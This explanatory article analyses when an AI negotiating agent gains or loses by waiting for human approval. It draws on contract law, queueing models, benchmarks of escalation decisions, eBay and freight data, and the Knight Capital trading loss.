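# Deals lost while an AI negotiator waits for human approval

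## What happens when a negotiating AI must ask before it agrees?

An AI negotiator is a software agent, usually built on a large language model, that bargains over prices and terms for a person or a company. Such agents already negotiate supplier contracts, but companies that use them are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A common compromise is to let the agent close deals on its own up to a set limit and require it to ask a person above that. That person may be busy, and the other side may not be willing to wait.

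Few studies have directly measured how many deals are lost while an AI negotiator waits for human approval, or whether the wait also produces better bargains. Most of the evidence comes from people who needed approval before agreeing to deals in sales, bank lending, procurement and auctions. If few good offers lapse during the wait, AI agents with fixed limits are enough for most commerce, but if many do, competition will favour firms that give their agents wide authority, even if that is risky.

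### A truck at $2,480, valid for 20 minutes

In an invented case, a furniture maker needs a truck from Memphis to Denver today. Its buying agent may book one for up to $2,400. If no truck leaves today, the load can go tomorrow for $2,700, including the late-delivery penalty. At 14:00 a carrier offers a truck for $2,480 and holds the price until 14:20.

The agent finds almost at once that the price is $80 over its limit, and by 14:01 it has asked the operations manager for approval. The request sits unread for twelve minutes because the manager is on the phone with a customer. She opens it at 14:13, looks up what tomorrow's truck would cost, and approves at 14:17. The agent receives her answer within seconds and sends its acceptance, which reaches the carrier by 14:18. If the phone call had run five minutes longer, the offer would have expired before she decided.

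The furniture maker is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom a negotiator acts and who bears the result. The manager only answers on its behalf. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also distinguish the party that grants authority from the operator who handles approvals. "Principal" comes from agency law and fits software loosely. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both assent to it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that an AI agent is not an agent in law. The firm can still be bound by deals its software makes. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that publishes model rules for international commercial contracts, gives the example of a car maker and a parts supplier who set up a system that orders components whenever stocks run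 low. Those orders bind both companies, even though no human was involved in placing them, because both agreed to use the system.

The agent's *mandate* is the set of limits within which it may agree without asking, here a price of up to $2,400. AP2's *Agent Authorization*, part of a protocol for payments by AI agents, uses the word similarly. The user approves the content of a mandate and then delegates it to the agent. A mandate is different from a *reservation value*, which is the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. *What is the Reservation Point in Negotiation?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes this as the point where a party is indifferent between the deal and its best alternative. The furniture maker's alternative is tomorrow's truck, so its reservation value is $2,700.

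The firm would pay between $2,400 and $2,700, but the agent may not accept a price in that range without approval. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built this kind of range into a benchmark for language models that negotiate on behalf of consumers. Each simulated principal sets one threshold for automatic acceptance and a second, worse one that the agent must never cross, and the agent must ask about any offer in between. Almost all the harm from delay occurs in that range, because the agent can accept better offers immediately and the principal would not want worse ones.

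Sending the offer to the principal for a decision is a *referral*; engineers tend to say "escalation". *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025), a design for AI agents in business-to-business negotiation, describes how this works. An agent with a band of $50,000 to $60,000 meets a supplier who asks for $62,000. The software logs the event, notifies the principal and pauses the negotiation. The message must state where the talks stand, which limit is at stake and the options with their trade-offs, and end with an explicit request for a decision. The paper reports no measurements of the design, and its list of required message contents omits the time the offer expires, which is the fact a manager most needs when a truck is on hold only until 14:20.

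Real freight agents work similarly. In February 2026, the logistics software company project44 (2026) launched an agent that negotiates renewals by itself within price thresholds, eligible carriers and contract parameters set by the customer. It refers new carriers and spot opportunities (one-off bookings at the going market price) to the procurement team, with an analysis and a recommendation. In a second text, *From event-based to proactive*, project44 makes the stricter promise that a person confirms every contract. Under both descriptions, spot bookings, whose prices change fastest, wait for a human decision.

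### Latency, window and what the agent does meanwhile

*Escalation latency* is the time from when a negotiator needs an answer to when it can act on that answer. In the freight case it was 17 minutes. Writing the request took one minute, the request then sat unread for twelve, and the manager spent four reading it and thinking. A faster model would have saved only seconds. project44 advertises that its agent engages the market "in seconds rather than hours", and as software gets faster, the time a message sits unread makes up a larger share of the total delay.

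The *offer window* is the time during which an offer can still be accepted, and it is a little shorter than it looks. Under UNIDROIT's model rules, which are not binding law by themselves but closely follow the UN sales convention on these points, the period starts when the offer is sent, whether or not anyone has read it, and the acceptance must arrive before the period ends. The manager's approval at 14:17 therefore left time for the acceptance to arrive, but an approval at 14:19:50 might not have.

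What the agent does while it waits can matter as much as how long it waits. The agent might use the time to haggle, but under the same rules a counter-offer counts as a rejection. UNIDROIT gives the example of a seller who promises to hold an offer for two weeks. The buyer writes back asking for different terms, the seller declines, and the buyer can no longer accept the original offer even though days remain. So an agent that proposes $2,400 at 14:02 may have ended the offer to sell the truck for $2,480 before the manager has seen it. Just asking whether the price could come down would normally leave the offer open.

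The agent also cannot say "we accept, subject to approval" and treat the truck as booked, because under these rules an acceptance that depends on later sign-off by the buyer's own board does not count. *Provisional acceptance*, in which the negotiator agrees now and the principal can confirm or cancel within a set time, works only if the counterpart agrees to it.

### How an offer runs out

The carrier in the invented case set a fixed deadline, which is the simplest kind of time limit. If the carrier means what it wrote, the truck is available until 14:20 and gone after that. An offer with a short deadline, chosen so that the receiver cannot compare alternatives, is called an *exploding offer*. Even an honest deadline is not always final, because UNIDROIT lets a seller who is still interested treat a late acceptance as valid by telling the buyer without undue delay.

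Stating a deadline also does not always commit a party to keep its offer open until then. UNIDROIT gives the example of a travel agency that urges a client to book a cruise within three days because there will probably be no places left afterwards. That statement alone does not oblige the agency to hold the offer for that long. The main threat to the client is that another customer may take the cabin at any moment, so no delay is safe. If each minute carries a one-in-forty chance that another shipper books the Denver truck, about 35 percent of such trucks will be gone after 17 minutes, and every minute saved, including the first, lowers the chance of losing the truck.

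Some offers end because the price keeps moving. In an example in a contract-law text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, Karen offers Gary a block of oil stocks whose price fluctuates by the hour. Gary gets the offer an hour before the market closes and accepts two hours after it opens the next morning, having seen the stocks jump. If Karen named a fixed price, he is too late. If the price was to be the market price at delivery, the offer may still be open. The law allows less time to accept when the seller's risk is greater. Price changes can also undo agreed freight rates. When trucks are scarce, carriers reject loads they had contracted to carry because the open market pays more, and project44 put the share of rejected loads above 14 percent. A price change, unlike a rival, often leaves the deal available on different terms, which may even be better.

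A counterpart may also slowly lose interest while waiting. Zhao and Li describe a job candidate who asks for $105,000 when the recruiter's agent may offer at most $100,000, so the agent must ask the hiring manager. There is no deadline, and the candidate may have no other offer, but after a week without a reply they may begin to have doubts about the firm. Fading interest is the hardest of these limits to measure because no record will show when the job stopped being attractive.

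Many offers state no time limit. Under UNIDROIT (2016), the receiver of such an offer has a reasonable time to accept, which depends partly on the speed of the means of communication. An oral offer must be accepted immediately unless the circumstances indicate otherwise, and the official comment treats offers communicated electronically in real time as oral. This seems to cover two AI agents exchanging messages within seconds, so an offer between them could lapse almost as soon as the receiving agent stops to ask for approval. An agent that says openly that it needs approval, and gets no objection, is probably in a better position, though that depends on the circumstances.

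### What counts as a lost deal

Suppose the manager's call runs long and the $2,480 truck goes to someone else. The firm ships tomorrow for $2,700 instead, so the delay costs it $220. A report on "lost business" would probably show the size of the contract, which has little to do with that loss.

If the carrier had asked for $2,750 instead, the manager would have refused, so the company would have lost nothing by letting the offer expire. Liu allowed for such cases. In a tenth of the benchmark's scenarios, no acceptable agreement exists and the only correct result is to walk away. A company that counts every expired offer as a deal lost to its approval process will overstate the damage.

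A delay can also cause a partial loss. If the carrier comes back at 14:25 asking for $2,560, the firm can still book the truck, but the delay has cost it $80. Liu scores agreements on a scale that reflects this, (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the agreement reached, r the reservation value and v* the best value a faithful agent could have obtained. If $2,480 was the best price on offer, a booking at $2,560 gains the firm $140 of a possible $220 and scores about 0.64. No booking and a booking at exactly $2,700 both score zero, as they should, since the firm is indifferent between them. If a different carrier offers a truck for $2,450 at 14:30, the lapse has saved the firm $30.

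All of this assumes that someone knows the reservation value. In the invented case, the manager had to look up the cost of tomorrow's truck before she could decide. Company records seldom contain such a figure for offers that didn't lead to a deal, and researchers mostly see only whether a deal closed.

### Hard deals are the ones that agents refer

In nearly all the evidence, the offers an agent refers differ from those it can accept alone, so comparing their closing rates doesn't show how many deals were lost to waiting. Suppose the freight agent handles 1,000 offers in a year. In 800 of them the price falls within the mandate, and 90 percent close. In the other 200 the price is higher, the agent refers the offer, and 60 percent close. Waiting doesn't explain the whole gap of 30 percentage points, because these trucks were more expensive and the manager would have turned many of them down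 even if she had answered instantly. If 70 percent of the referred offers would have closed with instant answers, waiting accounts for ten points of the gap, or 20 lost deals, but if only 60 percent would have closed, it accounts for none.

Comparing quick approvals with slow ones does not reliably show how many deals are lost to waiting. Managers approve easy cases quickly and take longer over doubtful ones, which fail more often anyway, so the comparison can overstate the harm from delay. It can also understate the harm, because a manager who sees that an offer is about to expire will answer that one first. The fastest answers then go to the most fragile offers, and speed appears not to help. The comparison also misses some offers entirely, because a salesperson who expects a slow reply may never ask for approval.

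The cleanest way around the problem is to choose at random which of a set of similar offers need approval, or how long the answer takes. If nobody will run such an experiment, a rule change can substitute for it, such as a company raising its approval limit overnight while the market stays the same. One can also compare purchases just below a limit with purchases just above it, since prices of $2,395 and $2,405 should be about equally hard to agree on. This comparison fails if the other side aims for a price just under the limit, which is a realistic concern with AI agents. Depending on the model, the agents in Liu's benchmark revealed their threshold for automatic acceptance in up to 20 percent of episodes, and the scripted counterpart exploited it.

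Researchers can repeat the same negotiation with AI agents, which is impossible with people. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had language models play seven bargaining games with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult and who had to consent before a deal became final. They ran each combination of game and model 100 times per setting. Hard games appear equally often in both settings, so the difficulty of the deal cannot explain a difference in results. However, the way the agent learns the user's preferences could also affect the results. The agent has to ask the simulated user for them, but when no user is present, it finds them in its instructions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of needing consent with the effect of learning the preferences in conversation.

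Neither benchmark tracks elapsed time. Consulting the user takes up a turn in Pan and colleagues' games, as does asking the principal in Liu's scenarios, which allow at most ten turns, but the simulated human replies at once. The benchmarks can therefore show how asking affects a negotiation, but not how waiting does. Testing that would require offers that expire after a set number of minutes and a principal whose response time is varied at random.

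## When is waiting for the principal worth the risk of losing the offer?

Even without such a test, one can work out how fast a principal has to answer for asking to pay.

### What asking is worth

In another invented case, a sawmill offers the furniture maker a small lot of oak at a discount. The price is within the buying agent's mandate, so the agent could accept at once. The boards have an 80 percent chance of suiting the workshop, which would leave the firm $100 better off than buying elsewhere, and a 20 percent chance of being the wrong grade, which would lose the firm $150. The agent cannot tell from the listing whether the boards are suitable, but the production manager could.

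Accepting without asking is worth a = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = $50 on average. Refusing is worth zero, because these values are relative to the firm's next-best alternative. If the manager looks first and always judges correctly, the firm buys only the good lots, which is worth b = 0.8 × 100 = $80 on average. A perfect review therefore adds $30 by avoiding the expected loss on the bad lots.

The firm gets the $80 only if the offer is still open when the answer arrives. If S is the survival probability and c is the cost of the manager's attention, the agent should refer the offer when

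S·b − c > max(a, 0)

where max(a, 0) is whichever is larger, a or zero. If attention costs nothing, asking about the oak pays when S is above 50/80, or 0.625. If the review takes $5 worth of the manager's time, S has to exceed 0.6875. An offer more likely than that to vanish is one the agent should simply take, accepting that one lot in five will be bad.

The zero in the rule matters when accepting without review would lose money on average. If only half of such lots suit the workshop, for example, accepting blind loses an average of $25, so an agent deciding alone should refuse. With a perfect review the offer is worth $50, so even a one-in-ten chance of a timely answer makes asking worth $5, before subtracting the cost of the principal's attention. If the offer lapses while the agent waits, the firm loses nothing, because the agent would otherwise have refused it.

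The same holds for any offer outside the mandate, such as the truck at $2,480. The agent cannot accept it alone, so a slow manager is no reason not to ask. Slow replies may justify raising the limit, but the principal has to decide that beforehand, by comparing a with S·b − c for all the offers the agent could then accept alone.

### How reply times turn into survival probabilities

The simplest assumption about the manager is that she is as likely to answer in one minute as in any other, however long the request has been waiting. Replies then come at a constant rate m, the average wait is 1/m, and the chance that she has still not answered after time t is e^(−mt). For an offer with a fixed deadline D,

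S = 1 − e^(−mD).

If her replies take two hours on average, m is 0.5 per hour. A four-hour window gives S = 0.86, so asking about the oak is worth about $69, more than accepting without asking. With a one-hour window, S falls to 0.39 and asking is worth about $31, so the agent should accept without asking. The two options are worth the same when the window is about 1.96 hours, or 2.33 hours if the review costs $5.

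When the danger is a rival buyer who may turn up at any moment, at rate r, the formula is

S = m/(m + r).

The chance that the principal's reply arrives before a rival does, S, is the reply's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If a rival takes four hours to appear on average, S is 0.67 and asking is worth $53, compared with $69 for a firm four-hour window. Both offers last four hours on average, but the rival quite often arrives in the first hour. An offer that faces both this rival and a four-hour deadline is worth about $51 if the agent asks, hardly more than if it accepts without asking.

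The manager answers at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and her answer adds $30, so a short wait gains the firm $15 an hour on average. The rival arrives at a rate of 0.25 per hour and takes away a purchase worth $50, so waiting costs $12.50 an hour. If rivals arrive more often than once every three hours and twenty minutes, the cost exceeds the gain and the agent should not wait at all.

When an offer has a firm deadline, the agent can ask the principal, wait, and accept just before the deadline if no answer has come. For the oak with a one-hour window, this is worth 0.39 × 80 + 0.61 × 50, or about $62, which is more than either accepting at once or waiting for an answer however long it takes. This strategy requires that the agent has authority to accept, and it doesn't work against rivals, who could take the deal at any moment.

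*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) gives a general version of this calculation. For each moment at which a person might reply, it takes the quality of the decision, subtracts the harm from waiting that long, and weights the result by the probability of a reply at that moment. The paper's strategies include asking someone and taking the decision back after a set time.

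They had learned the need for this from experience with their research group's software assistants, each called Friday, which rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for talks. An early version asked its user for a decision and waited indefinitely for the answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted alone, and this led one Friday to wrongly cancel the weekly research meeting. The value of a fallback therefore depends on how well the agent decides without help. For the oak that decision is worth $50, but for the lot with even odds the right fallback is to let the offer lapse. The later version weighed the harm from waiting against the risk of a bad decision, and could also postpone a meeting to allow more time for an answer. A negotiating agent could similarly ask the sawmill to hold the oak until the afternoon.

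### One manager, many agents

A firm that runs one buying agent will probably soon run twenty, and their requests may all go to the same manager. Suppose she takes five minutes on average to review a request, or twelve an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour, the average time to an answer, including the wait behind earlier requests, is 1/(12 − λ) hours. When requests rise from six to ten an hour, that average rises from 10 minutes to 30, and the chance of an answer within half an hour falls from about 95 percent to 63 percent.

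These figures come from the standard model of a queue with one server. In this model, requests arrive at random moments, review times vary at random around their average, and the manager does nothing but review requests in the order they came. In practice, agents that watch the same market would tend to send their requests in bunches, which makes the waits longer. On the other hand, the manager in the model reviews even requests whose offers have expired, and software that removed these would shorten the queue.

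*SARC* (2026), a design framework for overseeing AI agents, applies the version of this model with several reviewers. Stricter referral rules increase the number of requests, and waits grow more than proportionally as reviewers approach full load. When two managers each receive ten requests an hour, an answer takes 30 minutes on average, but sharing a single queue of twenty requests an hour cuts that to about 16 minutes.

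The next table covers oak lots with half-hour windows and one manager. The last column gives the total hourly gain compared with accepting every lot without checking.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Chance of an answer in time | Value of asking, per lot | Gain per hour from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 min | 95% | $76 | $156 |
| 7 | 12 min | 92% | $73 | $164 |
| 8 | 15 min | 86% | $69 | $153 |
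| 10 | 30 min | 63% | $51 | $6 |
| 11 | 60 min | 39% | $31 | −$204 |

An agent that considers only its own offer would still ask at ten requests an hour, because $51 is more than $50. At that rate, almost all the benefit of having a manager is gone. The firm does best at about seven requests an hour and should let its agents accept the remaining lots without asking. The two rates differ because each request delays the ones behind it. At seven an hour, one more request costs the other agents about $23 in lapsed offers. The rule should use this figure for c, since the manager's wages for five minutes are small by comparison.

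Several recent papers reach the same conclusion in general form. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise the usual assumption that asking an expert has a fixed cost, and replace it with a "shadow price" that rises with the backlog, so a longer queue requires a stronger reason to ask. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive an optimal rule that compares the expected cost of the model's error with the cost of the review plus the congestion it will cause later. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking account of the queue helped a great deal once questions piled up, but brought no benefit when experts cleared each question before the next one arrived.

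It is less clear how much money is at stake. In simulations in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), counting the delay each question causes others as part of its cost cut total cost by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with simple rules such as "always ask". Compared with a more careful policy that ignored only congestion, the saving was 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48. In another experiment, language models carried out purchases in which they had to find the longest acceptable delivery time, either in old records or from a scripted manager. Pricing the manager's attention saved about 11 percent when she was rarely available and searching the records was expensive, and almost nothing when she was always available. The costs in this study come from late completion, and no supplier's offer expires, so the savings could well be larger when offers can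 lapse.

According to the study, an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking early, because it can do necessary work while it waits for the manager's reply. For example, the buying agent could ask about the grade of the oak first, then work out the delivery cost while it waits. Agents should also be able to withdraw a question. In the study they do so when they find the answer themselves, but a lapsed offer is an equally good reason.

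### Whom to ask, and about what

If the manager has time for only seven requests an hour, the agents should send her the offers for which her review adds most, which are those with the largest gap between b and a. These need not be the largest contracts. Her review may add more to a small, risky lot of unfamiliar wood than to a big repeat order at a familiar price, where she may have nothing to improve.

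Garicano (2000) studies this division of labour inside firms in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Acquiring knowledge and matching a problem with someone who can solve it both take time and effort. The most efficient arrangement is therefore often for production workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who learn only the rare, hard ones. Nobody has to know in advance who can solve a given problem, because each layer passes up whatever it cannot solve.

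In Garicano's model, answering a question takes up a specialist's time, so the number of workers one specialist can support depends on what the workers know. Suppose each buying agent handles seven offers an hour and refers one in ten. A manager who can take seven requests an hour can then support ten agents. If the agents learn to recognise grades of oak and refer only one offer in twenty, she can support twenty. For a firm with overworked approvers, giving the agents better information may do as much as hiring a second manager, and it carries less risk than raising the limits.

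Garicano's account leaves out the time that requests spend in a queue. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) includes it and finds that letting less skilled workers handle most tasks saves money, but tasks that must pass through several layers take longer. In the oak example, if the offer stays open for four hours and one manager takes two hours on average to answer, asking is worth $69. If a director must also approve, and takes another two hours on average, the chance that both answers arrive in time is 59 percent. Even if the director's review costs nothing, asking is then worth about $48, which is less than accepting blind. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) likewise finds that urgency tends to flatten hierarchies when the gains from specialisation are substantial, and suggests that a concern for speed may help explain why firms have removed layers of management.

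### When the manager knows no more than the agent

All these calculations assume the manager's judgment is perfect. If she approves every good lot but catches only half of the bad ones, b falls from $80 to $65, the required survival probability rises from 0.625 to 0.77, and with two-hour replies the break-even window grows from about two hours to nearly three. If she approves everything, b equals a and asking can only lose money.

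Some evidence suggests that reviewers of AI work drift in that direction. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, and manual review can become a habit. Anthropic published the figure while arguing for less manual review, and a high approval rate alone proves little, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if only 3 percent were bad. But if 3 percent of oak lots were bad, accepting blind would be worth $92.50 and perfect review $97, so even a perfect reviewer would have to answer fast enough for more than 95 percent of offers to survive for asking to be worthwhile.

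Changes in approval rates over time are more telling. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' approval rates for code written by AI agents rose by roughly nine percentage points as they gained experience with it. Among people who reviewed several agents' code, the rise was similar for each agent, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than that one product improved. However, this group was too small to settle the matter, and approving code is different from approving a purchase. A firm can easily check its own case by adding some known bad offers to the manager's queue and counting how many she stops.

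### Long silences and late answers

Real reply times do not follow the constant-rate assumption. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), half of email replies came within 47 minutes, but the mean reply time was over 19 hours because a few took extremely long. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* tests which of two curves better describes such waits, and both make very long waits more likely than the constant-rate model does.

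The average is then a poor guide. Suppose the manager is at her desk three times out of four and answers in 15 minutes on average, but is otherwise away and takes seven and a quarter hours, so her overall average is still two hours. For the oak with a one-hour window, asking is now worth about $61 instead of $31, and the agent should ask. If an hour passes without an answer, which would not change the remaining wait in the constant-rate model, the manager is almost certainly away and the expected further wait is nearly seven hours. The agent should then try someone else or fall back on its own decision.

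Multiplying S by b also assumes that an answer's value is unrelated to its speed. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested this in *Late but Valuable* with a language model that accepted or rejected simulated laboratory samples. If the model's answer came late, the system rejected the sample. Over 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones, because the model thought longest where thinking helped most. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of all answers predicted about twice the value the system obtained. When every answer is valid, the error equals the share of answers on time, times the share late, times the difference in average value between late and on-time answers.

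It is an open question whether human approvers show the same pattern. If a manager takes longest over the most valuable purchases, the simple rule is too favourable to asking. If she approves good lots quickly and puzzles over bad ones, the rule is too pessimistic about asking, because the firm loses nothing when a bad lot lapses while she thinks. S should be the survival probability for offers she would have approved, so a firm that estimates it from its records should leave out the offers she turned down.

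### Agents that misjudge what needs review

The rule also depends on the agent accurately estimating its chance of being wrong. Suppose it estimates that 5 percent of the oak lots are bad when 20 percent are. It then calculates that accepting without asking is worth $87.50 and perfect review is worth $95, so it asks only if S exceeds 0.92. With a four-hour window and two-hour replies, it accepts without asking and makes $50 on average, when it would have made $69 by asking.

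DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found errors of this kind in eight language models, most of them small. The models made predictions about matters such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then chose whether to act or hand the decision to a person. They overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how much confidence they required before acting. One would typically act once its accuracy passed about 53 percent, while two others had estimated thresholds above 100 percent, so they would mostly hand over even decisions they were certain to get right. Larger models were not consistently better.

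Some of this is easy to fix. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly whether to ask 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. A small model they trained on worked examples of calculating whether to ask made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. A negotiating agent will seldom have that figure for an unfamiliar supplier.

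Recognising that something is missing can be harder than weighing a known risk. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and gave agents a way to ask for them. Models from early 2026 that solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks with full information solved only 4 to 24 percent when they had to notice the gaps themselves. Some rarely asked, and others asked many irrelevant questions. Newer models may do better. In the purchasing study by Wang and colleagues, a later OpenAI model correctly recognised in all 367 searches whether the records contained the missing requirement, but it was looking for a known requirement.

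With a price limit, an agent doesn't have to judge how sure it is, because it only has to compare two numbers. But since the limit covers only price, the agent refers the truck at $2,480 to the manager even when the firm should clearly take it, and goes ahead with the doubtful oak deal without asking because the oak is cheap.

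## How long do offers stay open, and how fast do people answer?

To apply the rule for asking, a firm needs to know how long its offers last and how quickly its managers reply. Offers stay open for anywhere from a few millionths of a second in stock trading to months for a signed supplier quote. Most people who answer a message do so within hours.

### How fast people reply

The largest set of figures comes from *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, which followed two million Yahoo Mail users in pairs who had each replied to the other at least five times. The most common reply time was two minutes, half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90 percent came within a day. Replies took longer when messages were long or arrived at night or on a weekend, so an agent that sends its manager a long analysis on a Friday evening will probably wait longer for an answer.

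These figures leave out emails that never got a reply. On days when users received more mail, they answered a smaller share of it, but no more slowly. An overloaded manager can therefore look quick in a firm's records while many requests go unanswered. Suppose the lot of oak is on offer for 24 hours and 90 percent of the manager's answers arrive within that time. If she answers every request, asking her is worth $72. If she never answers a third of them, asking is worth $48, slightly less than the $50 from accepting without her. Asking her, then accepting just before the deadline if she hasn't answered, is worth $68.

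People who haggle online take longer than people who answer email. On eBay, a feature called Best Offer lets a buyer propose less than the listed price, and the two sides can then exchange counteroffers. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, found that the median counteroffer took about an hour and a half. Around a fifth came within ten minutes, and at least 80 percent within 12 hours. Airbnb hosts were slower. Fradkin (2017), in *Search, Matching, and the Role of Digital Marketplace Design in Enabling Trade*, found that just over half of hosts' acceptances came within three hours of the guest's first message, and fewer than a tenth took more than two days. Over 30 percent of rejections took more than two days, probably because a host gains little by rejecting someone quickly.

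If managers behave like Airbnb hosts, whose slowest replies are mostly refusals, their average reply time overstates the deals lost to waiting, because the refused deals would not have gone ahead anyway. The comparison may not hold, since hosts earn money when they accept, and a manager may gain nothing by approving an agent's purchase quickly.

### Markets too fast for approval

When news changes the value of a share, the old price stays on the exchange for a moment. Fast traders race to buy or sell at that price, while the trader who posted it races to cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using exchange messages that include failed attempts. The data covered 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Stocks in the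 FTSE 100 index of large companies each had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, while the median email reply takes several hundred million times as long.

Many share prices stand for much longer than a race lasts, so the figure doesn't describe every trade. But Aquilina and colleagues found that races made up about 20 percent of trading volume. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. For so small a gain, a person's time would cost more than the trade was worth, even if the price stayed available.

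Online advertising auctions are slower, but still too fast for people to answer. When someone opens a web page, an exchange offers the advertising space to many advertisers' software at once. Under OpenRTB, the industry's common protocol, the exchange can state how many milliseconds it will wait for bids. A typical limit is about 100 milliseconds, and later bids don't count. The advertiser's staff set the audience, maximum bid and daily budget beforehand, and review the results afterwards.

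Power plants sell electricity in a similar way. US grid operators generally decide every five minutes how much each plant should produce, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 825 (2016) requires them to settle payments at the same interval. A plant's owner states in advance how much power it will supply at each price, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that meets demand. A person could often approve a sale within five minutes, but each plant would need 288 approvals a day.

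### Knight Capital and limits set beforehand

People control all these markets with limits set in advance, and these limits work only if software enforces them. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new order-handling software, but one of its eight servers still ran old code. While processing 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of unintended orders to the market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

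Before trading opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the faulty code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The whole loss then happened in slightly less time than the median email reply takes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that would stop further orders.

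The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the commission adopted in 2010, already required such controls. Under it, brokers with direct access to an exchange must run automated checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The commission found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million.

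The freight example lacks the rule's limits on total exposure. An agent that may pay up to $2,400 for a truck can mistakenly book 500 trucks for $1.2 million without exceeding its mandate. A fast agent's mandate therefore needs a cap on total spending as well as a price limit. The software that enforces the cap should be separate from the agent, so that an error in one does not disable the other.

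### Making speed matter less

Markets can also change their rules so that tiny differences in speed are no longer profitable. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace the race for speed to exchanges handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news makes a posted price out of date, the trader who posted it sends one message to cancel, while many others send messages to trade at it. Even if all of them are equally fast, one of the others will usually trade before the cancellation arrives. Traders who post prices charge everyone a little more to cover these losses.

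Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then executes them together at the single price where supply meets demand. If ten traders all want to buy at an outdated price, they have to outbid each other instead of racing to be first. This pushes the price up towards the share's new value and protects the trader who posted the outdated price.

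Being faster still helps when news arrives so late in the interval that only the fastest traders can react before the auction. The share of news that arrives this late equals their speed advantage divided by the length of the interval. With a lead of 100 millionths of a second and an auction every tenth of a second, that is one in a thousand. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated these races would lower the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent.

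Whoever runs a market partly decides how long offers stay open, and eBay has changed its offer window several times. An auction every tenth of a second doesn't give a manager time to approve anything. A daily auction would, but traders would have to hold their positions for hours before they could react to news.

### What happens to unanswered offers on eBay

In 2012 and 2013, every offer and counteroffer on eBay's Best Offer expired after 48 hours. eBay cut this to 24 hours in 2021. On 24 March 2026, it gave buyers in the United States and Britain 96 hours to answer a seller's counteroffer (Morton, 2026, *eBay Best Offers Move To 4 Day Counteroffer Expiration*). Sellers still have only 24 hours to answer a buyer's offer, according to eBay's *Making a Best Offer*. eBay told sellers that the extra time for buyers could lead to more completed sales and fewer missed opportunities, but gave no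 figures. Sellers had complained about an earlier extension, partly because they cannot edit most of a listing while an offer on it is pending.

Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed about 25 million negotiations from the period when offers expired after 48 hours. Sellers accepted 33 percent of first offers, countered 27 percent and declined 40 percent. Overall, 45 percent of negotiations ended in a sale.

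Fong and Waisman used the same data and recorded how often offers expired. Buyers declined 55 percent of sellers' first counteroffers, but in 72 percent of those cases the buyer had let the 48 hours pass without answering. About 40 percent of these counteroffers therefore expired. Sellers declined 22 percent of buyers' counteroffers, and 34 percent of those had expired, so about 7 percent of buyers' counteroffers ended that way.

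Most buyers who let an offer lapse were probably not interested at that price and saw no need to reply, so the 40 percent should not be read as deals lost to slowness. Buyers and sellers had the same 48 hours and took about equally long when they made a counteroffer, but buyers were five times as likely to let an offer lapse.

Rival buyers rarely caused a deal to fail. In about 4 percent of cases, the seller sold the item to someone else before the buyer had answered the counteroffer. If those buyers would have accepted as often as the others, rivals prevented an immediate sale in fewer than 1 percent of all cases. Many eBay items have close substitutes, and eBay's bargaining feature is most common for second-hand and one-of-a-kind goods, which may wait weeks for a buyer, while a truck that leaves today attracts rivals much faster.

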